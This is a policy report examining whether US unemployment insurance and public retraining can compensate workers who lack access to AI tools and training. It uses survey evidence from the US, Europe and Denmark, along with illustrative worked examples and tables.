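# Can welfare systems make up for unequal access to AI tools and retraining?

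## What unequal access to AI means and what welfare systems insure against

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has spread unevenly across workplaces. Some employers buy good AI tools, train their staff and give them time to practise. Others provide nothing, so their workers use free chatbots on their phones. If promotions and better jobs come to depend on skill with AI tools, workers without the tools will fall behind.

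Many countries already run two kinds of programme for workers whose prospects have worsened. Unemployment insurance, funded by payroll contributions, pays a time-limited benefit to people who have lost a job and have enough work history to qualify. Public retraining pays for courses that prepare people for a new job or help them keep the one they have. Haocheng Lin argues in *Beyond Automation* (2025) that traditional welfare systems were not designed for unequal access to AI, and that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, would help to counter it.

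### Lin's division between AI-rich and AI-poor sectors

Lin, a researcher at University College London, sorts industries by how well they equip their workers. Finance, consulting and digital services are "AI-rich" because firms there have computing power, well-organised data and managers ready to use both. Education, care work, manufacturing, public administration and retail are "AI-poor", with tight budgets and old computer systems that slow adoption.

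Lin's argument covers the quality of workers' access to AI as well as who has a login. A worker with reliable tools and some support can build AI into daily tasks, learn from each attempt and improve, while one with a capped or unstable account asks an occasional question and learns little. Lin calls this a second-order digital divide, to distinguish it from the older divide over devices and internet connections. It leads to what Lin calls a technological asymmetry, a difference in prospects between workers who can use AI well and those who cannot.

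Lin then proposes a basic income, because workers in AI-rich firms gain experience and productivity every year while the usual benefits do nothing for people who missed out. Unconditional cash would let someone in an AI-poor job retrain, change sector or learn digital skills. Lin does not think the cash is enough, since it would not fix uneven infrastructure or gaps in training, so the wider plan also includes public money for computing power and AI education.

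Lin gives little measurement to support the division between sectors. Lin introduces it by referring to recent surveys and company reports in general terms, without giving an adoption rate for any industry. The literature review lists manufacturing as AI-poor, but the later analysis leaves it off the list. Lin mentions maps of AI diffusion without reporting figures from them, and leaves a full classification of who has access, and why, to future research. Lin also concedes that researchers are still working out how large the effects on pay and careers are and whether they last.

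AI use differs between industries. More than 60% of US computing and publishing firms use AI, against 25% of all US workplaces, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article on research by the bank Goldman Sachs. But a firm that uses AI may give it to only a few people at head office, so these figures don't show which workers have AI tools or how good those tools are.

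### How unemployment insurance works

In the United States, the federal government sets a framework for unemployment insurance and the states set the detailed rules. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), counts 53 separate schemes. They aim to replace part of the wages of involuntarily unemployed workers and to steady the economy in a recession by keeping those workers spending.

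In the United States, employers pay for unemployment insurance through federal and state payroll taxes. The federal tax is 0.6% of the first $7,000 each worker earns, or at most $42 a year, and mainly covers administration and other supporting costs. State taxes fund the ordinary benefits. Only three states require employees to contribute, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Topics*. Workers also contribute in many European countries.

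To claim unemployment insurance, a worker must have lost a job involuntarily and for economic reasons, must have earned enough recently to meet the state's threshold, and must be able to work, available and searching. States usually deny benefits to people who quit without good cause, lost the job through misconduct, or refused suitable work. The self-employed and people with no recent earnings are generally not covered.

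Someone who qualifies receives a weekly benefit that replaces part of their former wage and averaged $464 in fiscal year 2025. Economists call the share it replaces the replacement rate. Payments stop when the person returns to work or reaches the state's time limit, which is 26 weeks in most states and 30 in Massachusetts. In Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina, the limit can drop to 12 weeks, depending on economic conditions. Federal law adds extra weeks in states with high unemployment, but no state was paying them in fiscal 2025.

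These rules suit an insurer because a dismissal has a date, the employer can confirm it, and recent payslips show how much income was lost. Requiring the loss to be involuntary also stops people from quitting to claim benefits. A missed pay rise has none of these properties, because nobody can say when it should have come or prove that it would have.

In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, an article for the research group Equitable Growth, Monroe (2026) reaches a similar view from the programme's history. Its designers in the 1930s meant it to help individual workers through temporary downturns, not to retrain them or remedy a lasting change in the skills employers want. Monroe still sees a good deal of value in the benefit because it gives people time to look for a job that fits them instead of taking whatever comes up, and some studies find that the resulting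 jobs pay better and last longer.

### How public retraining works

Retraining works differently, because nobody builds up a right to it through contributions. The main US law is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), and Congress sets its funding each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Dislocated Worker Activities in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)* (2020) puts the law's main grants to states, which cover young people, adults and displaced workers, at $2.8 billion in fiscal 2020. Even allowing for the different years, that is much less than the $37.7 billion states paid out in unemployment benefits in fiscal 2025.

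Local job centres deliver it and admit people by two routes. One is for displaced workers ("dislocated workers" in the law), who lost a job because the work disappeared and not through their own conduct. They must have lost the job or received notice, have a solid connection to the workforce, and be unlikely to return to their old industry or occupation. They do not have to show whether AI or something else caused the loss.

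The other route is open to adults in general. eCFR's *Adult and Dislocated Worker Activities* (2016), which sets out the federal rules, allows training even for people who are still employed. The job centre must find that they need it to get or keep work that makes them self-sufficient, or that pays at least as well as their previous work. Applicants must also have the skills to take part, choose a course that leads to jobs within reach, and lack other grants that would cover the full cost. People who receive public assistance, have low incomes or lack basic skills get priority.

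The programme mostly pays for the course. The job centre usually opens an individual training account and pays a provider that the participant has picked from a state-approved list. State and local boards may cap the account's amount and duration. Centres can add some support based on need, but the account does not replace a wage, and participants who pay rent have to find most of that money elsewhere.

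### Losses that begin without a dismissal

These rules are a poor match for the problem Lin describes. Unemployment insurance pays out when a worker loses a job, but a worker without AI tools may keep the job for years and instead lose pay growth, the chance to move, or a share of the orders. Four hypothetical workers show how much the outcomes can vary.

An office clerk loses her job when her employer buys software that processes invoices. The welfare system was designed with workers like her in mind. She lost her job through no fault of her own, she has a steady earnings record, and her occupation is shrinking, so she can probably claim unemployment insurance and qualify for retraining as a displaced worker. She will have difficulty later if the benefit ends before she finds work or if her next job pays less.

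A care worker has a secure job in a residential home that provides no AI, and staff there write their notes by hand. Other homes might use AI to draft records and plan shifts, and their staff would learn to work with it, but he does not get that chance. He cannot claim any benefit because he has not lost his job. He might get a training place as a low-paid adult if the job centre accepts that he needs it, but his workplace would still be using paper forms when he finished the course.

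A freelance translator is losing orders because her clients now run their documents through AI and ask her only to check the result. The US government's *Common Questions* page on unemployment insurance explains that income from independent contracting generally does not count towards a regular claim. She may not qualify for retraining either. The definition of a dislocated worker includes self-employed people who are unemployed because of general economic conditions in their community or a natural disaster, but she still has a few clients, and she is losing work to AI rather than to either of those causes.

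A shop worker may want to change occupation before his prospects get worse. If he resigns to study full time, he will usually forfeit unemployment insurance, because states disqualify people who resign without good cause. If he stays, he must fit a course around his shifts. In principle he can enter WIOA training through the adult route, but the law provides little of the income and time he needs while he learns.

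### Lacking AI tools and being replaceable by AI

These four people's problems have different causes, and the difference matters for policy. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers estimate it by reviewing lists of each occupation's tasks and judging which ones software could take over. The measure does not show whether workers gain or lose, or whether they have any AI tools. A highly exposed accountant might get through twice as many clients, or might find that the clients no longer need an accountant.

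Many jobs in AI-poor sectors have low exposure. Care work is largely washing, lifting, feeding and comforting people, and a chatbot can't wash, lift or feed anyone. Much manual work has low exposure for the same reason. Lin writes that workers in badly equipped sectors are more vulnerable to automation, but also cites the finding from labour economics that demand holds up for low-paid service work. Both can be true of different jobs within a sector. In a care home without AI, for example, the payroll assistant is highly exposed and the care worker is not.

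The limited evidence available suggests that jobs are most at risk in the sectors that have adopted AI. Goldman Sachs finds that US industries outside manufacturing with higher AI adoption have weaker job growth, and that higher adoption also goes with higher unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that the slowdown is visible in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. This is a correlation across industries, and something other than AI may have slowed hiring in the same industries. Lin cites a research review with a compatible result: firms that adopted AI cut hiring for junior roles by about 13%. A young analyst at a consultancy that uses AI heavily may therefore be more likely to lose work than a care worker who has never used a chatbot on the job.

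This weakens the case for any single remedy. Money for displaced workers will go mostly to people in exposed occupations, some of whom had excellent tools. Money for tools and training would reach the care worker, who may be in no danger of dismissal but would struggle to move into an office job where employers expect fluency with AI. The translator fits neither description. An inexpensive AI subscription will make her faster, but her clients can buy the same one. People who are both exposed and badly equipped are probably worst off, such as a clerk in a public office with an old computer system, who gets no practice with AI before it replaces her.

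### The US labour market in late 2026

So far the United States has not seen mass unemployment from AI. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, though economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that unemployment could still fall because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker who kept a job could buy less with an hour's pay.

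Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that were never posted and teams that shrank as people left. It may also include cuts with other causes, since Monroe notes that employers cite AI whether or not the evidence supports them. Announced cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

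Goldman expects the current "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). In such a market, few people can claim a benefit that depends on dismissal, because few lose their jobs. Meanwhile, a shop worker who wants to change jobs finds few openings, and a laid-off clerk searches for longer. A graduate who never gets a first job isn't included in layoff counts and has no earnings record to support a claim.

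### Four questions to ask of any programme

Whether a given scheme could make up for unequal access to AI depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the harm open a claim?
2. Does the person qualify and apply?
3. Does the payment match the loss?
4. Does the programme change the person's tools or skills?

They are in this order because a generous payment does not help someone who cannot claim it. Unemployment insurance excludes the care worker at once, because nothing has happened to him that the law recognises. The translator's income has fallen, but she is excluded because of how she earned it. Many people who meet every condition never apply, because the forms are long or because they wrongly assume that they are ineligible. Little is known about how workers displaced by AI compare with other claimants. The California Policy Lab's research project *AI and the Future of Work* is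 meant to find out whether workers in exposed occupations enrol at the same rate as others and whether the benefit is adequate without training. Its results were not yet available in mid-2026.

Matching the payment to the loss is difficult. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a known wage for some months, which roughly matches what the clerk loses at first but not what she loses if she earns less for the next ten years. The shop worker's loss is the income he gives up while he studies. The care worker's loss, if there is one, consists of raises and openings that never came, and no official could calculate it from his payslips.

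A cash benefit can pay the rent during a course, but it doesn't teach skills, and Lin accepts that the same is true of a basic income. Retraining can teach skills, but the care worker would still need an employer to install the software in the home where he works, or a public body to pay for it.

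## Finding out who lacks AI tools and training

A care worker whose employer still uses paper forms lacks AI by any measure. Other workers are harder to classify because some use a free chatbot without their employer's knowledge, and others have a paid licence they never use. A government trying to count the workers who lack AI tools or training could measure four things: whether the employer provides an AI tool, whether the worker uses one, whether the employer offers training, and whether pay or output has changed.

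The share of workers found to lack AI tools or training can vary widely with the question asked, even within one survey. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, added questions about AI to its regular survey of consumers. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that 37% of employed respondents worked somewhere that offered no AI tools and another 11% somewhere that prohibited them, so 48% had no approved tool. But 61% had not used AI in their job in the past twelve months, and 84% had an employer that offered no AI training.

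The totals differ because each question counts different people. Asking about tools measures employers' decisions, and it wrongly counts people who use a chatbot on their own phone as excluded. Asking about use classifies those people correctly, but it also counts a roofer who has no use for a chatbot as excluded. The figure for people without training includes experienced users who taught themselves.

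Changes in pay or output are the hardest to measure. About 66% of AI users in the New York survey thought AI made them more productive, while 19% were still learning and found that tasks took longer. People may misjudge their own output, though, and a more productive worker does not necessarily earn more. To measure changes in pay, a statistical office has to link survey answers to payroll or tax records from before and after the tools arrived, as Denmark has done.

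### Differences between American workers

AI use in the United States rises steeply with education and income. In the New York survey, 58.7% of college graduates had used AI at work in the past year, against 22.9% of people without a degree. The figure was 15.9% for workers earning under $50,000 and 66.3% for those earning over $200,000. It was 42.7% for full-time workers and 24.7% for part-timers. The panel has only about 1,300 household heads, according to The Hill's *4 in 10 Americans think generative AI will reduce jobs*, so the figures for small groups such as the highest earners are rough. The post gives no breakdown by industry.

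*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses an online survey that also covers individual tasks. Each round reaches about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents read a definition of generative AI and the names of a few products, then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45% of workers answered yes. Respondents also see a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, and mark the ones they do and the ones AI regularly helps with. The survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that recruited people by random address and included households without internet access, which eases the concern that an online panel might attract people who like technology.

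They pooled four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 and found that 87% of computer research scientists and 80% of personal financial advisers used AI at work, compared with 14% of janitors, 10% of licensed practical nurses and 5% of animal caretakers. Most occupations fell in between, with many users and many non-users doing much the same job. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share passed 70% in only about one in six occupations.

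Lin's division of sectors into AI-rich and AI-poor is probably a weak guide to which workers use AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, and industry would probably explain even less because each industry contains many occupations. A programme for every school and care home would therefore cover many staff who already use AI and miss bank tellers who do not.

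Education and income may also matter less directly than the New York figures suggest. When Bick and colleagues predicted whether a worker would use AI for a given task, the task explained about 11% of the variation. Adding education, race, sex and age raised that only to 13%. This suggests that graduates use AI more often largely because their jobs contain more tasks that suit it. Allowing for fixed differences between individuals raised the figure to 44%, so some people use AI across most of their work and others hardly at all. This could be due to their skills, curiosity or employer, but the survey cannot separate these.

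A government could look for occupations where something is blocking AI use by comparing actual use with AI exposure. Based on exposure scores, Bick and colleagues would expect 54% of receptionists to use AI, but only 8% do. For medical secretaries the figures are 61% and 17%, and for bank tellers 52% and 18%. They suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills, follow fixed procedures or handle confidential data, though they did not test these explanations. The right help depends on the reason. A medical secretary whose clinic forbids staff to enter patients' details into a chatbot needs a tool that meets the privacy rules rather than a course in writing prompts.

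The same survey gives some support to Lin's claim that users pull ahead through practice. The average worker does 4.7 tasks, and people who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than recent starters. Enthusiasts might both start earlier and use AI more, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks were ones where AI is popular. A 10-point rise in AI use across a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points in the chance of using it for the task in question. This result assumes that, within a broad occupation, enthusiasts do not end up with the tasks that suit AI best.

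### European figures

Official figures for Europe cover more countries but are older. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, interviewed about 36,600 workers in 35 countries in 2024, mostly in the first half of the year. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 12% used generative AI for their job, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%. Men used it more than women, mainly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Exposure was more likely to lead to use among people who had a degree, did analytical work or had a say in how their workplace ran. Workplace size made no such difference.

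*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of workers and firms from 2025 and 2026 to compare AI use in the United States and Europe. According to *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2025), 43% of US workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% across six European countries. Differences in the workforce and in the mix of firms and industries account for 55% of that 11-point gap. Employer encouragement accounts for about four points, or 80% of the rest.

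These two studies support different policies. If a lack of encouragement is the main obstacle, governments should work through employers. Henseke puts more weight on workers' skills and their influence at work, which would favour training and consultation. Neither study was an experiment, and both findings could be true, since a well-run firm may hire skilled people, listen to them and encourage them to use AI.

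### Employer encouragement in Denmark

Denmark has the best evidence on what employers can change. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including office clerks, teachers, accountants and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of respondents' earnings, hours and occupation.

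The survey covered three things an employer might do: encourage staff to use chatbots, provide a company chatbot, or offer training. Where employers did none of these, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work at least once, and 7% used one daily. The share who had used one was 76% with encouragement alone, 69% with training alone, and 57% with a company chatbot alone. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

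Encouragement costs almost nothing, so it is striking that it ranks ahead of software and training. But employers chose these policies themselves, and those keen on AI may attract workers who are too. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, and the pattern remained after they accounted for the firm's size, age and productivity. They still treat the results as descriptive. Experiments that give tools to randomly chosen workers provide a firmer test.

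Employers' policies also affect the gap between men and women. The researchers' earlier paper, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, found that in the 2023 survey, the share who had used ChatGPT at work was 16 percentage points lower among women than among men with the same occupation. The gap remained between people doing similar work in the same workplace. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the first version of the linked study, found that a year later the gap in chatbot use was 12 points where employers did not encourage use and 5 points where they did. With employer training, it was 3.6 points.

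Training may help, since women in the 2023 survey were more likely than men to say that a lack of training was a barrier. Encouragement is less reliable because it narrows the gender gap in whether people have ever used a chatbot but, on its own, may widen the gap in frequent use. Bans cut overall use to about a third of its usual level and still leave about 80% of the gap in place.

The gap between women and men may have closed in private life. The Persistent, a newsletter, reports that about as many American women as men told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they used chatbots. Two years earlier, the gap was 11 percentage points. These figures cover any use, including recipes and homework, so they don't show that women have caught up at work.

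### Pay and hours

Danish chatbot users were already better paid than similar workers before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Humlum and Vestergaard found. Users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Chatbots did not cause these differences, because the people who took them up were already well paid. The differences therefore don't show that people without AI are falling behind.

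The researchers therefore compared how pay changed for users and non-users after that date. By December 2024 the average effect on earnings was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. Recorded hours did not change either. The results were the same for people who used chatbots daily, for those who reported saving more than an hour a day, and for workplaces that combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training. Users estimated that they saved about 3% of their working hours, and most of those who saved time spent it on other tasks.

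Comparing users with non-users would miss any change that affected both groups equally. The researchers think such changes are small, partly because these 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. A more serious limit is that the records end two years ago, when the tools were much weaker. The sample also contains no care workers, shop staff or cleaners.

The one clear difference between users and non-users was that users were more likely to have changed occupation since late 2022. Users who did so tended to enter better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That figure overstates AI's effect, since people who change occupation often get a raise and most of the comparison group did not change. It is also unclear whether the AI use or the move came first, because people new to an occupation may find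 a chatbot especially useful. Still, the finding suggests that a shop worker hoping to move into office work may have more to lose from lacking AI than a colleague who plans to stay.

Most non-users in steady jobs had not lost pay relative to users by the end of 2024, so a benefit that made up for such losses would have paid them nothing. The case for giving them tools and training depends on what might happen later, on their chances of changing occupation, and on whether AI makes the work easier or better. These reasons can justify spending money on access, but not yet on compensation.

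Newer studies cover output and jobs more than pay. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, though they do not claim that AI caused it. They found no clear link between AI use and employment. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, found weaker job growth in US industries that use more AI. The Danish records are one reason to be cautious about such correlations. Jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 declined in several exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

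### Errors that distort the count

The easiest mistake is probably to treat everyone who doesn't use AI as excluded. About 60% of employed people in the New York survey did not consider AI training important to them, and almost half of those said they did not expect to use AI in their job. Respondents without training also reported how much salary they would give up for an identical job that offered plenty of it. The average of 11.4% overstates how widespread demand is, because 61% would give up nothing and a minority named large amounts.

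People who already had access to training valued it more, and would want 24.2% more pay on average to take an identical job without it. Liberty Street Economics suggests two explanations, that people dislike losing what they have and that employers may offer training in the jobs where AI is most useful. The job offers were hypothetical, so the figures are not a guide to how much pay anyone would really give up. The differences between groups are more informative. Younger workers, people without a degree and people new to their job would give up significantly more pay for training, and workers without a degree are among the least likely to have it now. People can also lack interest because they have never seen a good tool, so researchers should ask why they don't use AI before recording it as a free choice.

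Counting licences is also a mistake, because many workers who are given AI tools don't use them. Among Danish workers whose employers supplied a chatbot but neither encouraged its use nor offered training, about 43% had never used any chatbot at work. Daily use was hardly more common among them than among workers whose employers did none of these things.

The figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish have a different weakness. They come from conversations with the companies' products, so they contain no information about people who never use them. A company's survey of its own customers would also miss these people. The companies also have to guess each user's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists this as a task. Lawyers and researchers also edit documents,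 but as part of other tasks. The companies' figures agree poorly with the worker survey, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.34 across tasks, and not much better with one another.

The last problem is that data go out of date quickly. Henseke cites earlier survey work in which generative AI use among US workers rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, so a figure can be badly out of date within 18 months. The 12% for Europe describes workplaces in early 2024 and is now useful mainly for comparing countries. Exposure scores also become outdated. The scores used in the receptionist comparison assume the abilities of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the same method gives noticeably different scores with newer models. A government would do better to ask a few questions every quarter than to run one large survey every five years.

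### A sector where 30% of workers use AI

Suppose a region has 1,000 social care workers and a survey finds that 300 of them use AI at work. The other 700 may not all be missing out. To find out who is, the survey could borrow the method of Bick and colleagues and ask non-users which tasks they do. It would then ask those with suitable tasks whether they have an approved tool, and those with a tool whether anyone has offered to train them. The invented numbers below show how the 700 might divide.

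| Non-users | Number | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No task where AI would help | 350 | Nothing in the present job; a course if they want to change occupation |
| Suitable tasks, but no approved tool | 200 | A tool that meets privacy rules, then training |
| A tool, but no training | 100 | Training in paid hours, and encouragement from managers |
| A tool and training, but prefer not to use AI | 50 | Nothing, unless their reasons reveal a fault in the tool |

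The care worker with the paper forms belongs among the 200, since AI could draft his records. A cleaner at the same home is probably among the 350. She loses nothing by not having AI in her present job, but if she wants to become an office administrator, her lack of practice with it will count against her. Giving her an AI tool at the care home would not fix that.

The order of the questions matters. Suppose 300 of the 350 people with no suitable task also have no AI account. A survey covering only tools would find 500 workers without an account, and a government that bought 500 licences would waste 300. A survey covering only training would not show that 200 people have nothing to practise on after the course.

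The government can also use the survey to set a sensible target. If all 300 people who lack a tool or training began to use AI, the rate in this sector would rise from 30% to 60%. The remaining 40% would be people who have no use for AI or don't want to use it, so spending more to reach them would achieve very little.

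## Testing whether unemployment insurance reaches the workers affected

About 27% of unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Post-Pandemic Reforms to Unemployment Insurance*. This share, called the recipiency rate, was around 50% in the 1950s and 40% in the 1960s and 1970s. The Department of Labor's *Regular Program Insured Unemployment as a Percent of Total Unemployment* shows it falling to 30% in 1984, perhaps partly because states tightened their rules when their funds ran short.

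Dividing the number of people on state benefits by the number of unemployed people gives a rough check on the 27%. At the end of February 2026, 1.85 million people were on state benefits and 7.57 million were unemployed, a rate of about 24%, according to *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026), an article by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers. The same calculation for early 2025 gives 27%. In 2024, fewer than 9% of unemployed people in Kentucky received benefits, compared with nearly 59% in Minnesota, according to the group's *Seven Ways States Can Support More Workers with UI* (2025).

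Unemployed people include graduates looking for a first job, parents returning to work and people who resigned, and unemployment insurance was not designed to cover most of them. A low share of unemployed people receiving benefits therefore doesn't prove that the programme is failing the people it insures. Following a claim from the loss of a job to the last payment helps show who goes without benefits and why.

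### From losing work to filing a claim

An unemployment insurance claim starts with a qualifying event, usually a layoff, and layoffs are currently rare. New claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November 2026, the lowest since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). The four-week average was 194,000, down from a peak of about 251,000 in June 2023 (Brown, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, 2026).

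The person must then meet the work-history and earnings rules. States generally look at about 12 months of earnings, which shuts out many part-timers and newcomers to work. Some states also refuse people who had to leave work because of illness or child care. Large groups have little or no coverage. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* cites estimates of 16.5 million self-employed workers in 2025, for whom no employer pays payroll tax, and 4.8 million part-timers who wanted full-time work. Another 1.2 million people earned a bachelor's degree in 2024, and those new to work may not have earned enough to qualify.

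Nearly 75% of unemployed people had not applied for unemployment insurance, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey covering 2022, cited in *AI job disruption is here* (Munis, 2026). About 41% of all unemployed people did not apply because they thought they were ineligible, and 13% because they expected to find a job soon. Another 7% or 8% didn't need the money, disliked the idea of benefits, didn't know about them or had trouble with the application.

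Equitable Growth describes the people who did not apply as potentially eligible. Many of those who thought they were ineligible were probably right, but others were wrong. For instance, many people believe that resigning always rules out a claim, but harassment or a breach of employment law can count as good cause for resigning. People who belonged to a union in their last job are twice as likely to apply, partly because unions help with the forms.

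### Approval, the weekly amount and the maximum weeks

Only about 55% of applicants in the survey received benefits. About a quarter of applicants say their employer tried to contest the claim, according to Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia University professor whom Munis interviewed. Employers have a reason to contest claims, since federal law requires states to charge higher taxes to firms whose workers lose their jobs more often.

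If a quarter of unemployed people apply and 55% of applicants succeed, 14 in 100 receive benefits, which is about half the official recipiency rate. The two figures come from different years and methods. The official rate divides a count of claims by a survey estimate of unemployment, and some of those claims come from people working reduced hours, whom the survey counts as employed. People also tend to underreport benefits in surveys. The 14% is therefore probably too low, but the survey behind it is still useful for showing why people don't apply.

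The average weekly benefit was $492.33 in the 12 months to July 2026 (Department of Labor, 2026). In 2025 the regular programme paid $34.4 billion to 5.3 million people, or about $6,500 each. Benefits replace less than 40% of wages on average, according to *Unemployment insurance*, an Economic Policy Institute report (Perez, 2025). In 2024 they replaced 57% of wages in Hawaii, 51% in Washington and 48% in Massachusetts.

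Equitable Growth puts unemployment benefits in Florida and Arizona below 15% of average weekly wages. That may not be comparable with the other figures, because claimants tend to earn less than the average worker, so their benefits are a smaller share of the average wage than of their own past wages. But the legal maximums clearly differ between states, from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington.

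A cap on weekly benefits affects well-paid workers most, and they include many of the people in AI-exposed jobs. California replaces half of a worker's previous pay, up to a maximum benefit of $450 a week. Someone who earned $900 a week gets the full 50%, but a software developer who earned $2,000 a week gets less than 23%.

Recipients drew benefits for an average of 15.9 weeks in the year to July 2026, and 36% used up their entitlement. The median unemployed person has been out of work for more than ten weeks, up from eight in mid-2023. In Arkansas, Florida or North Carolina, which now pay benefits for only 12 weeks, someone unemployed that long who claimed on the first day has less than two weeks of benefits left.

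### Why claims stayed flat while unemployment rose

The number of unemployed Americans rose by nearly 700,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, yet the number receiving benefits hardly changed. The National Employment Law Project attributes much of this to state rules and procedures. Unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points in both Oregon and Florida during 2025, but the number of people on benefits rose by 17.9% in Oregon and fell by 12.8% in Florida. The number on benefits fell by more than 20% in Arkansas, Arizona and West Virginia, even though unemployment rose in those states.

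Economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of San Francisco and Atlanta, whose findings The Regulatory Review summarises, instead attribute the rise in unemployment since mid-2023 mainly to people taking longer to find work, and less to layoffs. Slower hiring leaves more people unemployed who never had a claim, so claims give little warning if employers respond to AI by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Both explanations are probably right. If job searches get longer in a state that pays benefits for only 12 weeks, more people run out of benefits before they find work, so the number on benefits can fall while unemployment rises. The state comparison is only suggestive, because states also differ in who lost work. For example, federal layoffs helped raise the number on benefits in Virginia by 27%. And in Delaware and Minnesota, unemployment rose by more than a percentage point, but the number on benefits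 grew by less than 2%.

### AI-exposed workers in California's claims

California has the most detailed evidence on claimants whose jobs AI could affect. Claimants there pick their occupation from a list. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) gave each occupation an AI exposure score and called the top quarter of scores "high". People from high-exposure occupations, such as software developers and customer service representatives, filed 30.3% of new claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019.

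The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which is updated monthly, shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The average fell slightly to 49,800 claims a month in October 2026. Claims did rise in the San Francisco Bay Area, in technology industries, and among people with a bachelor's degree in high-exposure jobs. Monthly claims from this last group rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026.

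AI may not be the cause, since technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly insurance records for the whole country and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic explains the later figures less well, but they do not confidently attribute them to AI.

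They also looked at six large employers that publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Allowing for normal turnover, about 58% of the affected workers filed a claim within ten weeks. That is more than twice the share of unemployed people in the 2022 survey who applied, probably because these workers had a clear qualifying event and a recent employer on record. Filing does not guarantee payment, and staff at large technology firms may find the forms easier than clerks in small offices would. Still, the finding suggests that insurance can reach workers displaced by AI if they were employees and were dismissed.

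### The test applied to four workers

The steps of a claim can be combined into a rough estimate of how much of a loss the insurance replaces, averaged over many people in the same position:

Share of loss replaced = chance that the harm qualifies × chance that the person is eligible × chance that they claim × replacement rate × share of jobless weeks covered

The table applies this to the office clerk, the care worker, the freelance translator and the shop worker, using illustrative values. The clerk's chance of being eligible multiplied by her chance of claiming is set at about 58%, to match the California layoffs. The calculation assumes that every eligible claim succeeds. The clerk is out of work for 30 weeks, and the shop worker resigns to take a 40-week course.

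| Worker | Harm qualifies | Eligible | Claims | Replacement rate | Weeks covered | Share of loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, 26-week state | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 20% |
| Clerk, 12-week state | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Care worker | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Translator | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Shop worker | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.4% |

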